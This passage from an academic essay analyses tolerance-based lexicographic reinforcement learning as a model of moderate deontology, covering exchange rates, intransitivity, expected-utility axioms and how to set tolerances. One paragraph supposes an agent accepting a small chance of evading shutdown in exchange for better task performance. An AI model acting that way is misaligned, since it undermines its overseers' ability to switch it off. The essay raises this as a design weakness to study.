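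*Beyond Scalar Rewards* illustrates the resemblance with a path-planning task. The agent has to reach a target by a short path, and its risk is the portion of the path that crosses an unsafe region. A strict order produces a path around the region. A weighted sum produces a shorter path through it, as does a risk limit above zero.

When policies may randomise, every policy that is optimal under a positive tolerance also maximises some weighted sum of V1 and V2. An agent can toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies, and the mixture's pair of values (V1, V2) then lies on the straight line between the pairs for those two policies. The attainable pairs, plotted with V1 across and V2 upwards, therefore form a convex shape. At any point on its upper edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it. The steepness of this line is λ, and the policy at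 that point maximises V2 + λV1.

The argument also requires that some policy stays strictly inside the cut-off (Slater's condition). Otherwise the line might have to be vertical, and no finite λ would work. Any positive δ satisfies the condition, because a policy that attains V1* is then strictly inside the cut-off, though λ may become very large as δ approaches zero. Skalse and colleagues include a tolerance in their Lagrangian method for this reason. Each policy update in their method also follows a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that change during training.

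### A choice that no weight selects

Without randomising, the attainable points can leave dents. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.3 has three options, and V2 counts lives saved:

| Option | V1 | V2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.3 | 1 | 1 − 0.3λ |
| C | −1 | 10 | 10 − λ |

The cut-off is −0.3, so A and B remain and the agent picks B. A weighted sum ranks B above A only if λ is below 3.3, and B above C only if λ is above 12.9. No λ meets both conditions, so this choice is not a trade-off at any fixed weight.

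B is still inefficient, since it saves about 3.3 lives per expected killing while C saves ten. If the agent may randomise, it replaces B with a 0.3 chance of C and a 0.7 chance of A. V1 is still −0.3, but V2 rises from 1 to 3. Unlike B, this mixture maximises a weighted sum, the one with λ = 10.

However, A, C and every mixture of the two also score 0 when λ is 10. With a slightly higher λ the agent would always pick A, and with a slightly lower one it would always pick C. The 0.3 lottery is therefore only one of many equally good choices under this weight, and only the tolerance fixes the odds. This helps explain a result by Szepesvári, reported in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), that in general one cannot solve a constrained problem by converting it into an ordinary problem with a single reward.

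Wray and colleagues prove that a weighted sum cannot always reproduce the policies of their model, but both tolerances in their example are zero. The example has four states, in each of which the agent can stay or leave. The first objective has priority in two of the states, and the second has priority in the other two. Under their method, the agent stays in all four. Staying in one pair of states requires weights of exactly 1/3 and 2/3, while staying in the other pair requires 2/3 and 1/3, so no single set of weights works. This result comes from reversing the order of priority, so it does not show whether a tolerance acts as a trade-off when the order is fixed.

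### One price in each world

A weighted sum uses the same λ in every problem, whereas with a fixed tolerance δ, λ varies from problem to problem. If Leona and Janik each have a tolerance of 0.3 and may randomise, both kill with probability 0.3. But one more unit of tolerance would save five lives in Leona's case and, say, five million in Janik's, so λ is 5 for her and 5,000,000 for him.

This suggests testing a finished learner by multiplying all the secondary rewards by a million and solving the problem again. A learner with a tolerance keeps the same policy, because the rescaling changes neither which policies are admissible nor which of them has the highest V2. An agent with a fixed λ may change its policy. With λ = 1,000, it refrains in Leona's case and kills in Janik's, as a moderate would want.

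The tolerance is therefore a trade-off within any one problem in which the agent may randomise, but the rate of exchange is not consistent from one problem to the next. This inconsistency hardly counts in its favour. An agent that refused to weigh killings against other lives at all might at least claim to respect the victim, whereas this agent lets the circumstances determine whether a killing is equivalent to five lives or five million.

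The results also depend on what the designer counts as one problem. Suppose a single agent will face both cases and has a tolerance of 1 for the two together. It uses the whole tolerance where it saves the most lives, so it kills the bystander and spares the patient. These are the moderate's verdicts, but they depend on the size of the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1.3, the agent would also kill the patient with probability 0.3. If it faced a hundred cases like Leona's and none like Janik's, a tolerance of 1 would let it kill one patient to save five people.

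A per-step tolerance does not even impose a common λ within one problem, because each state has its own filter, and that filter does not depend on the size of the benefit.

### Choosing in a circle

A weighted sum gives each option a single number, so its choices always fit one ranking. Choices made with a tolerance may not. Suppose δ is 0.3 and the agent cannot randomise:

| Option | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|
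| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | −0.2 | 1 |
| F | −0.4 | 2 |

The agent treats D and E as tied on V1 and picks E for its higher V2. It picks F over E for the same reason. But D and F differ by 0.4 on V1, which exceeds the tolerance, so it picks D over F. Its pairwise choices are therefore cyclic.

The psychologist Amos Tversky described this pattern in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), long before anyone used it in reinforcement learning. He imagines an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. If two candidates' scores differ by three points or less, the employer hires the more experienced one. Tversky calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

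He also tested whether people choose this way, using gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. From 18 Harvard undergraduates he selected eight who seemed likely to show circular preferences, and six of them did over five weekly sessions. They tended to pick the larger prize when two gambles had similar odds and the better odds when the odds were further apart. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders these data along with more than 20 other studies and argues that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences is still lacking.

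An agent that chooses in circles is open to a "money pump", in which it gives something up for each exchange and ends up with the option it started with. An agent with a tolerance would give up as much as one unit of V2 to exchange D for E, and the same again to exchange E for F. It would then give up any amount of V2 (any number of lives, if V2 counts lives) to exchange F for D, because the gap in V1 determines that choice.

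In a more ordinary example from Tversky, a customer intends to buy a car for $2,089 and adds one accessory after another, because each seems cheap compared with the price so far. When the total reaches $2,593, he realises he would rather have the basic car. A learner could make the same mistake if it compared each proposed change with its current plan instead of the best attainable V1. Every change could be within the tolerance while the expected number of killings kept rising.

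Tversky also shows how close the rule is to a trade-off. Suppose an agent compares options x and y by converting the difference on each objective into an advantage or disadvantage and adding the results. It prefers x when

φ1(V1(x) − V1(y)) + φ2(V2(x) − V2(y)) > 0,

where the functions φ1 and φ2 do the converting. The tolerance rule is a limiting case, in which φ1 ignores differences up to δ and gives larger ones overwhelming weight. Tversky proves that with two objectives, such choices are free of circles only if φ1 and φ2 have the same shape apart from a change of units. With three or more objectives, every function must be a straight line, which turns the rule into a weighted sum. The proof assumes continuous functions, so it does not rule out a strict lexicographic order. But it does suggest that someone who wants a smooth compromise between several ranked norms has to accept either fixed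 prices or circles.

### Measuring from the best option

The tolerance rule compares every option with the best one available instead of comparing options in pairs, so it always leads to a choice, even where pairwise comparisons would run in a circle. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) studies this kind of rule for choices from any set of options, with as many ranked criteria as it takes to leave a single option.

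With D, E and F all available, the cut-off is −0.3, so F is excluded and the agent picks E. If D becomes unavailable, the best V1 is −0.2 and the cut-off falls to −0.5, so F meets the cut-off and the agent picks it over E. The choice between E and F depends on whether D is available, even though the agent never picks D.

This violates what economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that removing an option the agent would not have chosen should not change its choice. A weighted sum always satisfies this principle. Manzini and Mariotti prove that their procedure satisfies only a weaker condition, which they call reducibility. It requires that, in any collection of choice situations, there is some pair of options such that removing the second makes no difference whenever the first is available. Here D and F are such a pair, because F's availability makes no difference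 as long as the agent can refrain altogether.

Randomising does not remove the problem. With all three options, the agent can mix them to reach a V2 of 1.5, and λ is 5. With only E and F, it always picks F and has tolerance left over, so λ is 0 and a slightly larger infringement would carry no penalty. Someone could exploit this by removing the option that infringes least before asking the agent to choose.

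A moderate might accept some dependence on the alternatives, since what an infringement averts depends on what else the agent could do. But moving from E to F adds the same risk of killing and the same benefit whether or not D is available. It is hard to see why losing an option the agent would have rejected anyway should make the extra risk acceptable.

A fixed floor avoids this problem. With a floor of −0.3, the agent picks E over F in both situations. Barrington's rounding avoids it too, because an option's rounded score does not depend on what else is available. A designer who cares most about consistent choices therefore has a reason to prefer a fixed standard, despite its other disadvantages.

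Tversky doubts that circular choices are necessarily irrational. Comparing options one criterion at a time saves effort and may approximate a person's real preferences well. He adds that such shortcuts depend on the world not being designed to exploit them, as his experiments were. An agent that deals with strangers cannot count on their not exploiting its shortcuts, particularly if they know its tolerance.

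### Which axioms the tolerance gives up

Expected utility theory offers a more general test. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between gambles amount to maximising the expected value of a single utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it finds p at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, it finds p at least as good as r.
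- *Independence*: if it prefers p to q, it still does so when some fixed chance of a third gamble r replaces part of each.
- *Continuity*: if it ranks p above q and q above r, there are odds at which a gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* states Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences satisfy the three axioms other than Continuity if and only if a list of utilities represents them, with the agent comparing expected utilities in lexicographic order. If the list has one entry, Continuity also holds and the agent maximises a single utility.

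A strict lexicographic order violates only one axiom of expected utility theory, Continuity. Suppose an agent ranks a harmless good deed above doing nothing, and doing nothing above a killing that does even more good. Continuity requires that some gamble between the good deed and the killing be exactly as good as doing nothing. No such gamble exists for this agent, because any chance of the killing makes the gamble worse than doing nothing, and with no chance of it the gamble is better.

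Giving up Continuity can be useful because it lets one objective matter infinitely more than another. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses this to design an agent that people can switch off. An instruction to shut down takes strict priority over the agent's task, so no amount of success at the task can justify evading it. A tolerance would weaken this guarantee. With δ = 0.01 and evasion as the only infringement, the agent could accept a 1% chance of evading shutdown in exchange for a tiny improvement in its work.

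A tolerance doesn't restore Continuity either. It only moves the jump. Setting δ = 0.3 moves it from a zero chance of the killing to a 30% chance, so the gamble between the good deed and the killing is better than doing nothing up to 30% and worse at 30.1%.

The tolerance also breaks Independence. The agent prefers D to F because F's V1 is 0.4 lower. Now suppose that the agent's choice takes effect only if a coin lands heads, and that D happens if it lands tails. The coin halves the risk and benefit of choosing F, giving a V1 of −0.2 and a V2 of 1. These are the same values as E's, so the agent now chooses F. The same reversal occurs with a floor of −0.3 and with Barrington's rounding to the nearest 0.5. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a similar example for constrained problems in general, in which preferences between two gambles reverse when each is mixed equally with a third.

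| Rule | Choices fit one ranking | Independence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| Strict lexicographic order | Yes | Kept | Broken |
| Fixed floor with clipping | Yes | Broken | Broken |
| Tolerance, comparing pairs | No, they can run in a circle | Broken | Broken |
| Tolerance, measured from the best option | No, they can depend on options the agent rejects | Broken | Broken |

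A learner with a tolerance belongs with constrained problems, in which an agent maximises one objective while keeping another above a limit. By Hausner's theorem, such a learner neither maximises a single utility nor is, strictly speaking, lexicographic. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows that, in a finite world with ordinary discounting, a strictly lexicographic agent always has an optimal policy that never randomises and is best from every starting state. A constrained agent may have to randomise, and its best policy may depend on where it starts. For example, an agent with an overall tolerance of 0.3 may plan 300 extra infringements for a one-in-a-thousand emergency, but only 0.3 if it starts in the emergency. The paper attributes this difference mainly to Independence, since a strictly lexicographic agent has such a policy even though its preferences violate Continuity.

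The learner could still be a model of moderate deontology even though it breaks Independence, because moderates may break it too. Someone who forbids killing one patient to save five, but allows a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so, also reverses a preference when the risk and the benefit shrink in proportion. Many people's views about everyday risks seem to have this form. The tolerance reproduces this reversal, but at the same level of risk whatever the benefit.

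### Whether moderates are trading too

A hidden trade-off counts against the learner only if moderate deontologists do not themselves trade infringements against consequences, and philosophers disagree about whether they do.

Smilansky (2003), in *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?*, argues that deontology by its nature has to override other considerations. If the only way to stop terrorists from destroying a city is to punish an innocent person, Smilansky accepts that punishing the person may be the right decision, but denies that anyone can make it as a deontologist. On this view, someone who lets constraints win below a threshold and consequences win above it is a pluralist, who gives weight to both. Only a learner with zero tolerance would then model deontology, and finding an exchange rate in a learner with a positive tolerance would not be a problem.

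Cook (2017), in *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, replies that constraints come first in the moderate's theory even though they can sometimes be overridden. One reason is that it takes a great deal to override them. Thomas Nagel suggests saving fifty innocent lives as an example of what could justify a killing, which Cook treats as weighting constraints over consequences by about 50 to 1. Cook concedes that a ratio of 70 to 30 or 80 to 20 might amount to pluralism, and holds that a deontologist must set a high threshold.

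This reply doesn't show that moderates avoid exchange rates. A moderate who holds that fifty lives outweigh one killing has compared the two in at least one case, and Cook's defence depends partly on the rate being high. Cook also borrows Michael Moore's image of a dam, where rising water does no damage until it spills over the top, but a weighted sum behaves in much the same way when the choice is about one certain killing. With λ = 50, the number of lives saved doesn't change the decision until it exceeds fifty. The two views differ more clearly over small risks and over several killings at once, where a weighted sum requires a benefit proportional to the risk or the number of killings and a threshold doesn't have to.

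Cook's other reasons concern how the moderate treats constraints. The moderate first asks how serious the wrong is, and only then what it would take to override the constraint against it. Cook, like Johnson, thinks the constraint still counts when an infringement is justified, so the act remains somewhat wrong. By contrast, letting bad consequences happen is not wrong at all while they stay below the threshold.

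The tolerance fits part of this description, since a designer can choose δ by considering only infringements, not the good they might do. But because δ does not depend on the good at stake, it cannot keep the exchange rate high. The rate is 5,000,000 to 1 in Janik's case but only 5 to 1 in Leona's, close to the 80 to 20 that Cook finds hard to defend as deontology. Whenever the learner has tolerance left over, λ is zero and a slightly larger infringement makes no difference to its choice. This does not fit Cook's claim that every infringement remains wrong to some extent.

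A weighted sum with λ = 50 does better on both points, because it keeps the rate at 50 to 1 in every world and penalizes every infringement. It still doesn't capture Cook's asymmetry between infringing a constraint and letting harm happen, because it gives weight to every life, starting with the first. A designer who agrees with Smilansky can set the exchange rate she thinks right, but a designer who agrees with Cook needs a rate that stays high in every world the agent might face, and no fixed value of δ guarantees that.

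## Setting the size of the tolerance

A designer who uses a tolerance has to choose its size, δ. No value of δ is equivalent to the moderate's stakes threshold, T, so she cannot choose T and convert it. She can work out what each value of δ would let the agent do, and then ask whether anything justifies choosing one value over another.

### What the number counts

Wray and colleagues gave the car in their driving example a tolerance of 10 seconds on its expected travel time, so that it could favour roads where it could drive itself. Any driver can judge whether 10 seconds is reasonable, and a tolerance on moral conduct needs a unit that is just as easy to judge. The most natural one is the expected number of infringements of a stated severity, such as 0.000001 killings or 0.1 broken promises.

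Scoring different kinds of wrong on one scale makes it hard to see what the agent may do. If a lie scores −1 and a killing −1,000, a tolerance of 1 permits one certain lie but also a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone. A designer who was thinking about lies might never notice. Giving each kind of wrong its own objective and tolerance avoids this. Penalties tuned to make training work, like the merchant's, are an even worse unit, because a tolerance on that scale would have no moral meaning.

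The designer also has to decide how long the tolerance lasts and how many agents share it. An overall tolerance applies from the agent's starting point, so a company that restarts its agent every morning with a tolerance of 0.01 killings accepts 3.65 expected killings a year, or 3,650 if it runs a thousand copies. It is safer to set a total for all the copies over their whole period of service and divide it by the number of copies and days. A total of 0.01 killings, shared among 1,000 agents for 1,000 days, leaves each agent one hundred-millionth of a killing per day.

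Miura and colleagues note that tolerances rest on the assumption that people find it easier to say how far from the best result they would go than to set a hard limit. That seems right for their example of a hybrid car, whose owner might give up a little energy so that the engine switches on and off less often. It is less obviously right for killings, because few people have a view about how many killings beyond the unavoidable minimum would be acceptable. Where perfect conduct is possible, though, the minimum is zero, so the tolerance and the hard limit are the same number.

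### From one choice to the whole policy

A per-step tolerance η applies afresh to every choice, so the losses can add up. The bound that Wray and colleagues prove covers the worst case, in which the agent gives up the full η every time. The first loss counts in full. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of the second to γη, of the third to γ²η, and so on, which gives a total of

η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ).

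An overall limit of δ therefore requires η = (1 − γ)δ. With γ = 0.99, a per-step tolerance of 0.01 can cost one whole infringement, and an overall limit of 0.1 requires a per-step tolerance of 0.001. The closer γ is to 1, the less the agent may give up at each choice:

| Discount factor γ | Per-step tolerance for an overall limit of 1 | Per-step tolerance for an overall limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
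| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that no better bound holds in general. Their example is a world with one state and two actions, where the first action earns η at every step and the second earns nothing. An agent that always takes the second action gives up η at each step, so its total loss is exactly η/(1 − γ).

The bound limits discounted infringements, but a moral limit should probably count later infringements as much as earlier ones. An agent with γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01 that makes 1,000 choices may commit ten infringements in expectation, although the discounted total stays below one. Setting γ to 1 would count every infringement in full, but the formula then gives a per-step tolerance of zero. If the agent makes a known number of choices, N, the designer can use η = δ/N instead. A limit of one infringement over 1,000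 choices then gives a tolerance of 0.001 per choice.

Tolerances this small rarely leave an agent much freedom. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* describes them as generally too tight for what users want. It also reports Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein's view that an algorithm can ignore the bound and still be useful, although it loses its guarantee. Wray and colleagues themselves say that designers can relax the bound in practice. In their driving example, an overall limit of 10 seconds with γ = 0.99 would allow only a tenth of a second per junction. By comparison, the model adds five seconds to every road for traffic lights, turns and other delays.

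Alcaraz tested a tolerance far above the bound. A taxi could shorten its trip by crossing a pavement tile, which a norm forbade. The strict agent avoided the tile, while an agent with a tolerance of 1 crossed it and earned more reward with one violation. The thesis explains this tolerance as permission for one violation, but the filter applies at every move, so with the thesis's discount factor of 0.99 the worst case is 100 violations. The taxi presumably stopped at one because only one short cut was worth taking, and a map with ten such short cuts might have led to ten violations.

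A designer can allow larger tolerances without raising the overall limit, for example by concentrating them in a few states. Wray and colleagues suggest something similar for manufacturing, where a firm might allow no slack on quality at critical stages. If an agent makes 1,000 choices but has a tolerance at only ten of them, each of the ten can have a tenth of the overall limit instead of a thousandth. The designer would have to know in advance which choices should have a tolerance.

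The other way to set η is to measure the actual shortfall. The bound assumes that the agent uses its whole tolerance every time, but a real agent uses it only where this serves the secondary objective. With a model of the world, the designer can calculate V1 for the finished policy, compare it with V1*, and raise η as long as the shortfall stays within δ. This assurance applies only to one policy in one world, so she has to repeat the calculation whenever either changes.

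### Percentages

For rewards of unknown scale, Skalse and colleagues suggest a tolerance equal to a share σ of the best available Q-value:

τ = σ × | max Q1(s, a) |.

They used 1% in randomly generated problems, 5% for navigating a grid and crossing a busy intersection, and 0.1% for a task in which a cart balances a pole without leaving a safe area. Percentages are also natural in ordinary speech. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of someone willing to arrive at most 20% later than they would by the fastest route.

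A proportional tolerance works for travel because even the fastest trip takes some time. With infringements, the best score is often zero, which makes the tolerance zero too, so the agent would still refuse to drive to the supermarket.

The tolerance grows with the amount of wrongdoing the agent cannot avoid. Suppose an agent cannot avoid 0.02 infringements per step. With γ = 0.99, its best attainable V1 is −2, so a 5% tolerance is 0.1 per step. By the worst-case formula, the agent could commit ten infringements on top of the two it cannot avoid. It is hard to see why unavoidable wrongdoing should entitle an agent to commit more avoidable wrongdoing.

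A tolerance set as a share of the best value also depends on where the designer puts zero. If she penalises each infringement with −1, perfect conduct is worth 0, so a 5% tolerance forbids every infringement. If she instead rewards each clean choice with +1, the same policies are best in a task that never ends, but with γ = 0.99 perfect conduct is now worth 100. A 5% tolerance then lets the agent give up 5 at every choice, which forbids almost nothing.

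Anyone copying the settings published by Skalse and colleagues should also check for a missing absolute value. Their formula takes the absolute value of the best Q-value, but their list of settings omits this step. Without it, a negative best Q-value makes the tolerance negative, and no action passes the filter, not even the best one.

Alcaraz's percentage version sets the tolerance as a share of the gap between the best and worst available actions, so shifting the scale's zero point makes no difference. A known fault is that adding a terrible option makes lesser wrongs acceptable. The rule can also be too strict when there are few options. With only two actions, the gap is the whole difference between them, so the worse one fails the filter at any percentage below 100. An agent choosing between going to the supermarket and staying at home therefore stays at home, even if going is only slightly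 worse. If it could also murder a neighbour, the gap would grow to 1, and a 10% tolerance would let it go shopping, but would also allow any action with up to a one-in-ten chance of killing someone.

| Tolerance | All options get worse by the same amount | The designer doubles every score | Someone adds a terrible option | Supermarket or home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | No change | Half as lenient | No change | Can go shopping |
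| Share of the best value | More lenient | No change | No change | Stays at home |
| Share of the range | No change | No change | More lenient | Stays at home |

A percentage tolerance suits engineering tasks in which the scale is unknown and the best score is well away from zero. A model of moderate deontology needs a fixed tolerance in stated units, because the meaning of a fixed amount does not depend on what else the agent could do. The designer must change the amount if she rescales the scores, but this is a minor drawback.

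### Sweeping the tolerance

Once the units are settled, the designer can test a range of tolerances to see what each one does. She solves the problem with a tolerance of zero, solves it again after each small increase until the policy stops changing, and plots V1 and V2 against the tolerance. Alcaraz's three actions illustrate what to look for.

| δ | Single action chosen | Its violations | Its reward | Violations when mixing actions | Reward when mixing actions |
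|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | a | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | c | 0.2 | 15 | 0.2 | 15 |
| 0.6 | c | 0.2 | 15 | 0.6 | 17.5 |
| 1 | b | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

An agent that must pick a single action switches from a to c when the tolerance reaches 0.2 and from c to b when it reaches 1, and its choice does not change in between. An agent that may randomise changes gradually, because it uses each increase in tolerance to shift probability towards the more rewarding action. Its reward still rises more slowly after 0.2, where the exchange rate λ falls.

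A jump is a bad place to set a tolerance. At δ = 0.99 the agent picks c, and at 1.01 it picks b, which is certain to commit a violation. A slight error in the estimate of V1 could have the same effect. The middle of a flat stretch is safer, because a small error or disagreement about the right number doesn't change the agent's choice there.

Miura and colleagues ran sweeps of this kind on larger problems. In one, a vehicle searches a four-by-four grid for a survivor and takes her to safety. The primary objective is to minimise rescue time, and the secondary one is to minimise fuel use. As the tolerance rose, the per-step method produced sudden jumps in both rescue time and fuel use. The overall tolerance, with randomised policies, allowed a finer balance between the two. With large enough tolerances, both methods produced the policy that uses the least fuel. A route-planning problem for a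 hybrid car showed a similar pattern.

They also varied the tolerance in a simulated car race with three ranked objectives: finishing quickly, changing speed as little as possible and keeping out of unsafe places. On one track the per-step method never gave up any time for the other two objectives, though its scores on those two were not much worse. On the other two tracks the methods reached similar scores, but the per-step method's scores fluctuated more. The same number is stricter as an overall tolerance than as a per-step one, so a fair comparison of such curves is between policies with the same V1.

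Scores can fluctuate even when the algorithm works perfectly. As Miura and colleagues explain, more slack on the first objective can improve the best attainable score on the second, and this tightens the constraint on the third. The effect matters for a designer who ranks several norms above the good. Suppose the agent must first avoid killing, then avoid lying, and only then save lives, and that its tolerance for lies is 1:

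| Plan | Expected killings | Lies | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Q | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| R | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

With no tolerance for killing, only P and Q remain. The agent must then tell at least two lies, and its tolerance of one extra lie allows three, so it picks Q and saves ten people. If the designer raises the tolerance for killing to 0.5, R becomes available. The minimum is now zero lies, so the agent may tell at most one and has to pick R. To avoid three lies, it takes a 50% risk of killing someone and saves nine fewer people. With only two objectives, raising an overall tolerance δ cannot lower V2, because a larger δ only adds policies to choose from.

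The spacing of the tested tolerances matters too. Skalse and colleagues varied the tolerance in the pole-balancing task from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and found that its effect was fairly gradual. Six settings were probably enough for that task. For a moral agent, the difference between a one-in-a-billion and a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing may matter more than any difference between tolerances above 0.2, and steps of 0.2 would miss it. Ten settings would cover the range from one in a billion to 1 if each were ten times the one before.

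### Why this number?

A designer who sweeps over values of δ may find that δ = 0.2 yields five more points of reward than δ = 0.1, but she must still judge whether those points are worth a one-in-five chance of a violation. Moderate deontologists face the same difficulty in setting the threshold T. If they hold that killing one person becomes permissible when it saves 1,000, they must explain why the threshold is not 900 or 2,000.

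Larry Alexander presses this objection in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). Michael Moore, in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), summarises Alexander's worry as the charge that thresholds are arbitrary additions that deontologists make to escape devastating counterexamples, and that they have nothing to do with the rest of the theory. Anthony Ellis raised a related problem in *Deontology, Incommensurability and the Arbitrary* (1992). If a constraint and the lives at stake have no common measure, nothing seems to settle how many lives are enough to override the constraint.

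The objection is often more serious for a tolerance than for a threshold. A moderate seldom meets a case that falls exactly at T. Whether T is 900 or 2,000, she refuses to kill one person to save five and agrees to do it to save a million. But an agent that has an overall tolerance and may randomise uses all of the tolerance whenever further infringements would do more good. With δ = 0.3, Leona kills her patient 30% of the time, and with δ = 0.2, 20% of the time. The exact number therefore affects almost everything the agent does. The objection is less serious for an agent that cannot randomise, because on a flat stretch of the sweep the designer only has to defend a range.

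One common reply is that thresholds are vague, like the number of grains needed to make a heap. Nobody can say where a heap begins, but three grains are not a heap and a million are. In *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, Cook (2017) notes that Nagel treats fifty lives as the number *at* which a killing becomes permissible. Cook himself speaks of the number *beyond* which it becomes permissible, and says that his argument does not depend on the difference.

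The program still needs an exact number. The designer could list the values of δ that reasonable people might defend and use the smallest, since a policy within the smallest tolerance is also within all the others. This is a sensible precaution, but the reply works less well for δ than for T because it needs clear cases at both ends. A one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone is clearly acceptable for an ordinary errand. A certain killing is clearly unacceptable to save five people, but it is not clearly unacceptable to save millions. The upper limit on δ is unclear mostly because it depends on the stakes, rather than because it is vague.

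Moore replies to Alexander that deontologists already need to explain why a constraint defeats the good in everyday cases, below the threshold. He argues that the more stringent obligation prevails, and that the same principle explains why the constraint loses once the stakes are high enough. If he is right, the threshold is not an ad hoc addition, since it marks the point at which the obligation to promote the good becomes more stringent than the constraint. The value of the threshold still has to be found. Moore accepts that stringency, for both constraints and consequences, needs a definition that does not assume which obligation prevails.

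This reply does not carry over to a fixed tolerance, because it depends on comparing the constraint with the good at stake, and δ does not vary with how much good is at stake. The reply would support a tolerance that rises with the benefit, or an explicit exchange rate.

Cook proposes to find thresholds democratically, by appealing to people's commonsense moral intuitions. He expects the thresholds to differ between constraints, since most people would lie to save a few lives but would not murder to do so.

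With a survey, the designer could at least explain where her number came from, and she would have a better basis for it than her own preference. The survey would not show that the number is correct, since a majority can be wrong, and people who disagree widely may produce an average that none of them accepts. Absolutists would answer zero for δ, but they create a further problem for T. They would say that no number of lives justifies a killing, so the answers would have no finite average, though the median would be finite if absolutists were in the minority.

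In that respect, it is easier to survey people about a tolerance than about a threshold. But respondents would want to know what the risk is for. They would presumably accept a greater chance of killing someone to stop an epidemic than to deliver groceries ten minutes sooner. Cook's method could therefore produce a tolerance for a delivery robot, whose errands all have similar value, but not for an agent whose tasks might range from delivering groceries to stopping epidemics.

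The designer could also ask people about T and use the sweep to find a matching δ. Suppose the sweep shows that the first 0.001 expected killings save 200 lives per killing, the next 0.01 save 60 per killing, and any beyond that save 5. If people agree with Nagel that fifty lives can justify a killing, she sets δ to 0.011, the point at which the rate drops below fifty. This gives her a reason for that exact number, but only in the world where she ran the sweep. In a world with fewer emergencies, the same δ would allow killings that save only five lives each. Since she has to settle on a rate of fifty to one anyway, giving the agent a weighted sum with λ = 50 would be simpler and more reliable.

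**Stochastic dominance.** Christian Tarsney offers a more ambitious answer in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018). He considers an agent who does not know whether an act would violate a constraint. Many deontologists say that she may act if the probability of a violation is below some threshold, and critics again ask what could determine that threshold. Tarsney derives it from stochastic dominance, a principle that most theories of rational choice accept. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

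We can work through a simple version. With probability p, a risky act would violate a constraint, so refraining is a strict duty. Otherwise the act is harmless and slightly better than refraining. A deontologist might rank the four possible results, from best to worst, as follows:

1. The agent refrains and thereby fulfils a strict duty.
2. The agent acts and does no wrong.
3. The agent refrains when nothing required it.
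4. The agent acts and violates the constraint.

Refraining leads to the first result with probability p and to the third otherwise. Acting leads to the second with probability 1 − p and to the fourth otherwise. Refraining has the better chance of the best result and never leads to the worst. Whether it dominates therefore depends on the chance of reaching at least the second result, which is p for refraining and 1 − p for acting, so refraining dominates when p is at least 0.5. Tarsney gives 0.5 as the threshold in the simplest case, and other assumptions lead to other values.

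This reply fits a tolerance best, because it limits the probability of an infringement and not the stakes. For the designer, though, its limit of 0.5 is very high. Dominance would not rule out the surgeon taking a 49% chance of killing someone for a slight benefit, and few moderates would accept that. Dominance only identifies risks that a rational deontologist must refuse, so it gives an upper limit on δ but doesn't determine how far below it she should go.

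The argument also depends on counting a fulfilled duty as an achievement. The usual scoring gives −1 for an infringement and 0 for everything else, so refraining earns 0 whether or not it was a duty. The first and third results then tie on the primary objective, and acting has some chance of a better result than refraining can reach. Refraining therefore no longer dominates at any probability below 1, and the limit disappears.

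Tarsney also considers how risks accumulate. Two acts may each carry an acceptable risk even though their combined risk is unacceptable. For example, two independent 30% risks give a 51% chance of at least one violation. He answers that deontologists evaluate acts relative to the choice the agent faces, so what is permissible for each act alone need not settle what is permissible for both together. A designer who sets a per-step tolerance still has to account for the accumulated risk, because the agent will make thousands of choices under the same rule.

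A more modest way to set the tolerance, δ, is to copy the risks that people already accept. If a trip to the supermarket carries a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone, a delivery robot that makes 20 similar trips a day would be expected to cause about 0.0000073 killings a year. The designer could set δ for the year at that figure. She can justify the number by pointing to the conduct it is meant to allow, and she can revise it if the roads become safer.

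A tolerance based on current practice inherits whatever is wrong with that practice, and people may accept the risks of driving mainly because they are used to them. The yearly total also needs a limit on each trip, or the robot could use its whole allowance on one reckless delivery. With both limits, the robot can do its job despite the small risk in each errand. It would still refuse to kill one person to save a million, because killing someone with certainty carries more than 100,000 times the risk it is allowed in a year.

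## Shrinking the tolerance to zero

A designer who cannot justify any particular tolerance might make δ as small as possible. At δ = 0 the tolerance rule is the strict order, so the learner is an absolutist. Whether a learner with a very small δ is nearly an absolutist depends on its options.

### A finite list of options

If the agent has finitely many policies and cannot randomise, the best V1 exceeds the second-best by some gap. A tolerance smaller than that gap excludes every policy below the best V1. Alcaraz's three actions have V1 values of 0, −0.2 and −1, so the gap is 0.2, and the agent chooses action a whether the tolerance is 0.19 or zero.

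The gap for the trip to the supermarket is one in a billion, so an agent with a tolerance of one in a million still drives. Discounting can shrink the gap even when an infringement is certain. With γ = 0.99, a promise that the delivery robot is sure to break 1,000 steps from now counts today as 0.00004 of an infringement. A robot with a tolerance of 0.0001 would make that promise if it gained anything by it.

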